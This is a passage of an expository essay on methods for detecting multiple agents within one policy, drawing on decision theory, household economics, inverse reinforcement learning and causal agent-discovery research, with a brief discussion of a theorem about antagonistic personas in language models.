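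Even then, the theorem doesn't show that hostile outputs become more likely or easier to elicit, despite what its name suggests, because it assumes that the model's distribution hardly changes. The rise in Waluigi's weight also depends on how the training run is described. Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues show how to reach any new distribution by keeping all the weights fixed and adjusting the members instead, and under that description Waluigi's weight doesn't increase.

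A second theorem states that bringing out the antagonistic persona and then suppressing it reduces the probability of a given set of bad outcomes more than reinforcing the benevolent persona alone, when the model's distribution may move only a limited distance. The theorem assumes a finite list of outcomes and changes small enough for a linear approximation. Lee and colleagues warn that their personas are components of a probability model and needn't correspond to any circuit or recognisable character inside a trained network.

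### Choices made by several selves

Economists have studied a similar question about people who seem to have conflicting preferences. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) starts from a record of which option a person picks from every possible menu. A single fixed ranking of the options explains all the choices exactly when they satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that an option chosen from a menu is also chosen from every smaller menu that contains it. Any violation therefore shows that one ranking is not enough.

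In a well-known violation, a diner picks chicken from a menu of steak and chicken, but steak when the menu also offers frog's legs. Two rankings explain this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. In general, Kalai and colleagues look for the fewest rankings for which every choice is the best available option according to at least one of them. Each ranking can be thought of as a self that chooses from certain menus.

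With *N* options, *N* − 1 rankings are always enough. Pick an option *b* that the person doesn't choose from the full menu. For each other option *a*, write a ranking with *a* first and *b* second. If the person chooses some *a*, the ranking with *a* first explains the choice. If the person chooses *b*, the menu must be missing some option *x*, so *b* is the best available option in the ranking that starts with *x*.

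Two rankings can explain any choices among three dishes, so the diner's behaviour is poor evidence for two selves if the restaurant serves only these three. Needing only a few rankings is more informative when there are many options. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of choice patterns that need fewer than *N* − 1 rankings shrinks to zero as *N* grows. With 20 options, this share is below 2 in 1,000 by their formula. Choices among 20 dishes that fit two rankings therefore have a very unusual degree of order.

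The minimum can still be far from the number of considerations someone would naturally use to describe the behaviour. The table gives the minimum for several procedures, some with 10,000 options.

| How the choice is made | Natural description | Fewest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Do the most moral thing, unless it costs too much; then do what is best for oneself | Two motives | 2 |
| Do the most moral thing, unless even that isn't moral enough; then do what is best for oneself | Two motives | 1 |
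| Take the second-best of 10,000 options or any subset | One ranking | 14 |
| Take the middle candidate, on a left-right scale, from any odd-sized subset of 10,000 | Two opposing pulls | 9,401 to 9,901 |

In the second row, a single ranking can reproduce the switch between motives. It puts every sufficiently moral option first, in order of morality, and the rest below them in order of self-interest. The minimum is therefore too low if two separate motives produce the choices.

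In the last row, it is far too high. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two fixed, opposite rankings, which the voter tries to balance every time, would explain the middle choice better. Their method can't find this explanation because it lets only one ranking decide each choice. They also acknowledge that counting rankings is crude, since the explanation for the diner is appealing partly because one simple condition, the presence of frog's legs, determines which ranking applies.

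### Why a theory needs a limit on the number

The diner's two selves could also both take part in every choice. Suppose one gives chicken, steak and frog's legs utilities of 10, 9 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 10 and 5. Each self rescales its utilities so that the best dish on the menu gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The diner multiplies the second self's rescaled utilities by 0.9 and adds them to the first's. With only chicken and steak on the menu, chicken wins by 1 to 0.9. Adding frog's legs raises steak's rescaled value for the first self from 0 to 0.9, so steak now beats chicken by 1.8 to 1.

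Unlike Harsanyi's weighted sum, this rule can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the rescaling depends on the menu. Ambrus and Rozen (2015) show in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* that knowing the exact rule typically doesn't let an observer test whether a group is making the choices. A fully specified theory of how the selves' preferences combine can usually explain any choices, provided that it puts no limit on the number of selves.

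In an earlier working paper, *Revealed Conflicting Preferences* (2008), Ambrus and Rozen found that, for a broad class of rules, the number of selves needed grows at most in proportion to the number of violations. If five selves per violation were enough, for example, fifteen could explain any behaviour with three violations. The claim that a policy contains at most fifteen selves could then be disproved only if the policy had more than three violations, and a claim that set no limit could never be disproved. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves from some other source. Researchers could count the people in a family, but they would have to examine the structure of a computer program.

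Once an observer has chosen an aggregation rule, behaviour can at best establish a minimum number of agents, not a maximum, because more agents can always share the same work. With utilities or a logarithmic pool, the observer can split any member into parts. With rankings, the observer can replace a self with two copies and divide its menus between them.

The smallest number of agents that can describe a policy also depends on the rule for combining them. If a fixed weighted sum of utilities or a logarithmic pool of distributions is allowed, the minimum is always one, because the result is itself a utility function or distribution that defines a single agent. The minimum can be higher only if the observer assumes something more restrictive about how agents combine, as economists do in tests of households and models of committees with vetoes.

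The number of agents also depends on what a single agent may take into account. The economist Amartya Sen, whom Kalai and colleagues cite, pointed out that a menu can carry information. A restaurant that serves frog's legs may have a better kitchen, so one diner with one set of tastes could sensibly order steak there and chicken elsewhere. The minimum of two agents holds only if the observer rules out using the menu as information in this way.

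Finally, the minimum assumes that agents are making the choices. An observer would also need two rankings to explain a lookup table of the diner's orders, which contains no agents.

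## Evidence that can show several agents in one policy

Committees with vetoes and couples who share a budget combine their members' preferences in ways that can show in their behaviour. An observer can also collect data beyond a policy's ordinary choices, most usefully through experiments that change what the policy's actions do.

### Refusals to trade

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) considers committees that must agree unanimously to any change. Suppose a two-member committee chooses among plain, pepperoni and mushroom pizza. One member gives pepperoni a utility of 1 and the others 0, while the second gives mushroom 1 and the others 0. The committee accepts a swap only if it lowers neither member's utility.

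If the committee has a plain pizza, it will swap it for pepperoni or mushroom, but once it has one of those, it refuses to swap it for the other. Its final pizza therefore depends on which offer came first. A single utility function over the three pizzas could explain both refusals only by ranking pepperoni and mushroom equally. But an agent that was indifferent between them would swap one for the other if the offer included any small bonus, such as a free olive, and the committee wouldn't.

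Preferences like these are incomplete, because the committee neither ranks one pizza above the other nor treats them as tied. They are still consistent in that the committee never trades in a circle, so nobody can charge it a fee for each swap and leave it with the pizza it started with.

With finitely many options, some committee with vetoes can reproduce any pattern of accepted and refused swaps that contains no such circle. The size of the smallest such committee is the pattern's order dimension, which is the smallest number of scales needed so that the policy accepts a swap exactly when the new option is no lower on any scale.

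Sometimes a committee needs more than two members. Suppose the toppings are mushroom, pepperoni and onion, and each pizza has one or two of them. A policy swaps a one-topping pizza for any two-topping pizza that includes the same topping, and refuses every other swap. Some member must veto swapping a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni-and-onion pizza, and some member must veto swapping a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom-and-onion pizza. If one member vetoed both, it would rank mushroom above pepperoni-and-onion, and pepperoni above mushroom-and-onion. But the policy accepts swaps that add a topping, so every member must rank pepperoni-and-onion at least as high as pepperoni, and mushroom-and-onion at least as high as mushroom. That member would therefore rank mushroom above itself, which is impossible. The same reasoning applies to every pair of toppings, so the committee needs at least three members,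 one to protect each topping.

A single agent that dislikes change could also behave this way, so the behaviour alone is not good evidence for several agents. To compare the two explanations, suppose each offer includes a bonus that all committee members value equally. The table shows how large the bonus must be before each policy accepts. The first single agent values either topping at 1 and loses 1 for every swap. The second values either topping at ½ and loses ½ for each topping it adds or removes.

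| Swap | Committee with vetoes | Single agent, cost per swap | Single agent, cost per topping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain to pepperoni or mushroom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni or mushroom to plain | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni to mushroom, or the reverse | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The test rules out the agent with a fixed penalty per swap, because that agent wants a bonus of 2 to go back to plain pizza. It can't rule out the agent that dislikes changing toppings, because that agent matches the committee on every offer. Adding more options would make this agent stop matching the committee, but an observer could replace it with one whose penalties depend on which two pizzas are being swapped.

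Memory causes the same problem. *Why Subagents?* describes a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. The post splits "New York" into two states that look identical from outside. No trade leads from one to the other, so the traveller's preferences between them are incomplete, and a committee can represent those preferences. But a single agent that remembers the last city explains the choices just as well.

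The post's best example is a financial market. How a market responds to a price depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which an outsider may not see. In this example, we already know that the traders exist. The post also conjectures that a scan of a human brain would reveal several optimisers negotiating with each other rather than one. It proposes to test this by examining the brain, since its theorem about choices doesn't settle the question.

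Wentworth later revised the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Vetoes can make a committee miss gains that all its members would welcome. Suppose the committee has pepperoni, and someone offers mushroom with a bonus of 0.6, then pepperoni again with another 0.6. The committee refuses the first offer because the member who likes pepperoni would lose 1 and gain only 0.6. Accepting both offers would have left it with the original pizza and a bonus of 1.2, which both members prefer, so they have reason to agree in advance not to veto such offers. The better their agreement, the more the committee will resemble a single agent, so a policy that never refuses such offers may still contain several agents that cooperate well.

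### How a couple responds to prices

Economists can look for several decision-makers in a household even if they see only its total purchases. They start with a single shopper who maximizes one utility function. Suppose the price of coffee rises slightly, and the shopper receives just enough extra money to afford the old shopping basket. The shopper may then buy a little more tea. This change in tea must equal the change in coffee after an equally small rise in the price of tea, again with compensation. The table of all such responses, called the Slutsky matrix, is therefore symmetric.

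Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, worked out what happens with more than one member. They make few assumptions about how the members settle conflicts, but require the outcome to be efficient, meaning that no other way of spending the money would make one member better off without making another worse off. For a couple, the matrix then has the form

*S* = (a symmetric matrix) + *u* · *v*ᵀ

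The column *u* lists how the couple's purchases change when power shifts from one partner to the other, and the row *v*ᵀ lists how much each price shifts power. Their product has rank one, so all its columns are multiples of *u*.

The reason is that an efficient couple acts as if it maximized *w* · (first partner's utility) + (1 − *w*) · (second partner's utility), where *w* measures the first partner's power. If *w* never changed, the couple would look exactly like one agent. But *w* may depend on prices. For example, a rise in rent might strengthen the partner with the higher income. Whichever price causes the shift, the couple moves its spending from one partner's favourites towards the other's in the same proportions. A household with *k* members has *k* − 1 independent weights, so the extra matrix can have rank up to *k* − 1.

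For instance, suppose that with power fixed, a small rise in the price of food would increase spending on the first partner's clothes by 1, and the same rise in the price of those clothes would increase spending on food by 1. If a higher food price also shifts power towards the second partner, the increase in spending on clothes may fall to 0.5 while the increase in spending on food remains 1. The difference shows that a fixed utility function alone can't explain the spending.

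An economist needs data on at least 2*k* + 1 goods to be able to reject the claim that a household has only *k* members. That means three goods to reject one decision-maker, five to reject two and seven to reject three. The difference between the matrix and its mirror image is zero for a single agent and has rank at most 2(*k* − 1) for a household of *k*. Its rank is always even, so rejecting *k* members requires a rank of at least 2*k*. With *n* goods the rank can be at most *n* − 1, because the budget ties the purchases together, so *n* must be at least 2*k* + 1.

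*Departures from Slutsky Symmetry in Noncooperative Household Demand Models* (Lechene and Preston, 2000) reports that Browning and Chiappori's tests on Canadian data rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone. For couples, the tests did not reject a departure from symmetry of rank one, which is what the theory predicts. This is impressive because the economists recovered a difference between one and two decision-makers from combined purchases. They could check the method's results because they knew how many adults lived in each household.

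Dauphin, El Lahga and colleagues (2008), in *Are Children Decision-Makers Within the Household?*, applied the idea to British households with two adults and one child aged at least 16, using a series of Family Expenditure Surveys. They showed how to infer a minimum number of decision-makers from the restrictions that the data reject. They found clear evidence that it may be wrong to exclude daughters, and children aged 16 to 21, from the household's decision-makers.

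However, the count assumes efficiency. Lechene and Preston studied couples who don't cooperate, where each partner spends their own income on what suits them best, given what the other buys. If both pay towards everything they share, such as heating, and both make the same trade-offs between shared goods, the extra matrix has rank at most two. If one of them doesn't pay towards some shared goods, the rank will generally be higher. So a departure of rank two might come from three people who cooperate or from two who don't.

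The rank can also be too low. Under the same conditions, two uncooperative partners with identical tastes produce a departure of rank at most one. If they have Cobb-Douglas utility functions, a standard type, the departure disappears and the couple's choices look like those of a single shopper.

The test is also harder to interpret for a policy of unknown design, because *w* in the equation above need not be one partner's power over another. It could be a single shopper's mood. Someone who becomes more cautious whenever food is expensive, and whose caution always changes their shopping in the same proportions, would also produce a symmetric matrix plus a rank-one matrix. In effect, the test counts hidden quantities that respond to prices. In a household, we can reasonably interpret these quantities as bargaining power because we know that people with their own tastes live there.

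A tester could still try the method on a policy by giving it budgets to spend at many different prices. But most policies don't buy anything, and those that do may not have fixed tastes, bargain efficiently or even spend consistently. The tester would have to establish these properties separately before interpreting the rank as a number of agents.

### Several goals in one record

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a policy's goal from a record of its behaviour, usually assuming a single reward function for the whole record. A multiple-intention version allows different parts of the record to have different reward functions and estimates each one.

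The standard procedure starts with a guess at, say, two reward functions and calculates how likely each run would be under each of them. It then refits each reward function, giving more weight to the runs that are likely under it, and repeats both steps until the reward functions barely change. This gives a list of reward functions and the probability that each run came from pursuing each one.

Suppose a robot makes 20 deliveries, each with ten forks in the path. Left always leads towards the kitchen and right towards the workshop. In half the runs it turns left at nine of the ten forks, and in the other half it turns right at nine. We can compare the explanations by how many bits each needs to record the turns:

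- With one fixed goal, left and right are equally likely overall, so the record takes 200 bits.
- With two goals, each run needs 1 bit to say which goal applies and about 4.7 bits for its turns. The whole record takes about 114 bits.

Two reward functions will always fit at least as well as one, so the comparison needs a penalty for the extra estimated numbers. One common penalty, the Bayesian information criterion, adds about 3.8 bits per number here. The second goal requires two more numbers, one for how reliably the robot pursues it and one for how often it applies. After the penalty, two goals still score about 79 bits better than one. A third goal wouldn't improve the fit and would add another 7.6 bits of penalty, so the procedure stops at two. Other methods choose the number of goals by how well the model predicts runs left out of the fitting, or use a prior that allows new goals but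 makes each one unlikely.

The gain depends on assuming that a goal lasts for a whole run. If the goal could change at every fork, the second explanation would need up to 1 bit per fork to specify which goal applied, and the saving would disappear. If we assume instead only that goals change rarely, the procedure can estimate when they switch. If switching carries no penalty, every turn is optimal for some goal, and the record puts no limit on the number of goals.

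A single agent can switch between goals, so even good evidence of a second goal doesn't establish a second agent. The robot might have a single goal of taking food to the kitchen and tools to the workshop, and the observer might have left the cargo out of the model. A thirsty animal that drinks and then looks for food also changes its immediate goal, but it is still the same animal. More generally, one reward function that depends on the time, the surroundings or the policy's memory can reproduce any switch between several simpler ones. The triangle that turned from one balloon to another in *Agents and Devices* was ambiguous in the same way.

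The procedure can also undercount agents. Two sub-agents that always compromise by using the same weighted sum of their rewards pursue one combined goal, so the procedure will find one reward function.

Conflict would be better evidence than switching. Suppose that on its kitchen runs, the robot goes out of its way to lock the workshop, which makes its workshop runs harder. A single agent that values both kinds of delivery has no reason to do this, but two agents that take turns might. However, a person who wants to quit smoking may throw away cigarettes to keep themselves from smoking later, and we usually count that as one person with changing preferences. Deciding that the robot is two agents requires a view about what makes an agent the same over time, which the record doesn't supply.

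### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose experiments instead of relying on a record of behaviour. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A company that sets prices for profit is an agent, because it would change its prices if customers became more sensitive to them.

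Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

The mouse has a 0.3 chance of getting the cheese if it chooses left, so it chooses right. If an experimenter makes the cheese more likely to be on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will choose left. It will also choose left if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually goes the opposite way from its choice.

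Kenton and colleagues represent this with a mechanised causal graph. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable, here the mouse's choice *D*, its position *X* and whether it gets the cheese, *U*. Arrows run from *D* to *X* and from *X* to *U*. The mechanised version adds a node for the rule that determines each variable's value. The rule for *X* is the chance of slipping, the rule for *U* is where the cheese tends to be, and the rule for *D* is how the mouse decides. An arrow from the rule for *U* to the rule for *D* means that the mouse adapts when the cheese moves.

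The procedure finds the arrows and then labels the agents:

1. For each pair of nodes, hold every other node fixed and vary one of the pair. If the other changes, draw an arrow to it.
2. For each arrow between two rules, test whether the system cares about the first variable for its own sake. It does if its decision rule still responds after the experimenter cuts that variable's effects on everything else, but stops responding when the decision itself no longer has any effects.
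3. Label a variable a utility if an arrow that passes this test leaves its rule, and a decision if such an arrow enters its rule.
4. Group decisions and utilities that these arrows connect, and count each group as one agent.

For the mouse, the arrow from the cheese passes the second step, but the arrow from the ice fails because the mouse cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. If the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up, the mouse would have no reason to respond to how slippery the ice was. The procedure therefore finds one agent, with one decision and one utility.

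The procedure can find two agents in actor-critic, a common design for machine-learning systems. A critic estimates the reward for each possible action, and an actor takes an action with a high estimate. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, while the critic's utility depends on how close that estimate is to the actual reward. The arrows connect the actor's decision only to the actor's utility and the critic's estimates only to the critic's utility, so the procedure labels two agents.

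But the experimenter had to list the critic's estimates as a separate variable before starting. Kenton and colleagues also draw the system with only the action, the resulting state and the reward. The procedure then finds one agent that pursues the reward, and they call this description accurate too, though less detailed. So an accurate experiment can find one agent or two in the same system, depending on which variables the experimenter chose to measure.

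The procedure provably recovers the correct agents for a given list of variables under certain assumptions. For example, every agent must respond optimally to each change, and the experimenter must be able to change every rule in a way that the agents can learn about. Agents also must not share a utility. If a robot helps a person and both have exactly the same goal, the procedure labels them as one agent. It also misses an agent whose decision affects only another agent's utility, even if the other agent's decision then affects the first agent's utility.

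The result of the test also depends on what is allowed to adapt. A thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't change its behaviour if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training process of a reinforcement-learning system as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, whose rules no longer change.

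A finished policy that learns from its observations during a run could still pass, since its later actions may adapt to what earlier ones did. But program B, the lookup table of a planner's outputs for every history, would adapt exactly as the planner does, though it contains no planner. The experiment can therefore show that a policy responds to the consequences of its actions, but not that it contains a planner.

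### Finding the boundaries

An experimenter who doesn't know which variables belong together could try to learn this from data. Gunnar Zarncke's unsupervised agent discovery is an attempt to find the boundaries of agents from raw data.

A boundary can be defined by a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all the influence between an inside and an outside. For an animal, the blanket would be roughly what it senses and what it does. If we know the values of the blanket, learning more about the outside doesn't help us predict the inside. A program could therefore search a recording of many variables for groups that are nearly independent of the rest, given the values of their blankets.

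The search is difficult because ten variables can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways, and twenty in about 52 trillion. A program therefore needs shortcuts. It also needs a limit on leakage across a border, and changing that limit can merge two groups or split one.

Finding a border doesn't establish that there is an agent inside it. A sealed flask of reacting chemicals has an inside that the outside affects only through the glass, but the flask isn't an agent. The observer still needs a test for what is inside, such as the one in *Discovering Agents*. A search for borders could supply candidate variables for that test's experiments, but it can only divide up what somebody has recorded. For example, two planners inside a computer program will not appear as two groups in a recording of the program's final actions.

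### A policy that offers only its output

Suppose a tester can give a policy any input but see only its combined action. For most of these methods, some way of combining two sub-agents would leave a trace in the policy's behaviour, but a single agent could leave the same trace.

| What the tester does | How two sub-agents could become visible | A single agent with the same behaviour |
|---|---|---|
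| Offers swaps from different starting points | Each can veto a change | Changing what it has is costly |
| Varies prices and budgets | Their relative power depends on prices | Its tastes depend on prices |
| Fits several reward functions to long runs | They take turns | Its goal depends on circumstances |
| Changes what the actions do | They control separate decisions with separate goals | It has two unrelated tasks |
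| Searches for boundaries | They can't, because nobody has recorded the inside | Any |

The fourth row needs explanation because the procedure of Kenton and colleagues counts an agent only if it has at least one decision of its own. Suppose two sub-agents, one wanting cheese and the other water, jointly control a mouse's single choice. Arrows from both utilities lead to the same decision, so the procedure finds one agent that wants both. If the mouse makes two choices, and the first affects only the cheese and the second only the water, the procedure finds two agents, even if one ordinary mouse made both choices. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment of this kind could distinguish these cases, and assume that only separate agents make their decisions independently.

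None of the methods detects sub-agents that combine by a fixed weighted sum or a logarithmic pool, or a sub-agent that stays idle. Using several methods on the same policy can rule out some simple alternatives, as the pizza offers ruled out a fixed cost per swap, but not a single agent with enough memory and complicated enough preferences.

The pizza committee and the single agent that dislikes changing toppings respond identically to all the offers in the table, but an experimenter with access to their internals could tell them apart by removing a part of each. If the member who likes pepperoni were deleted, the committee would trade pepperoni for mushroom but still refuse the reverse. If the single agent's dislike of changing toppings were deleted, it would be willing to trade in both directions.
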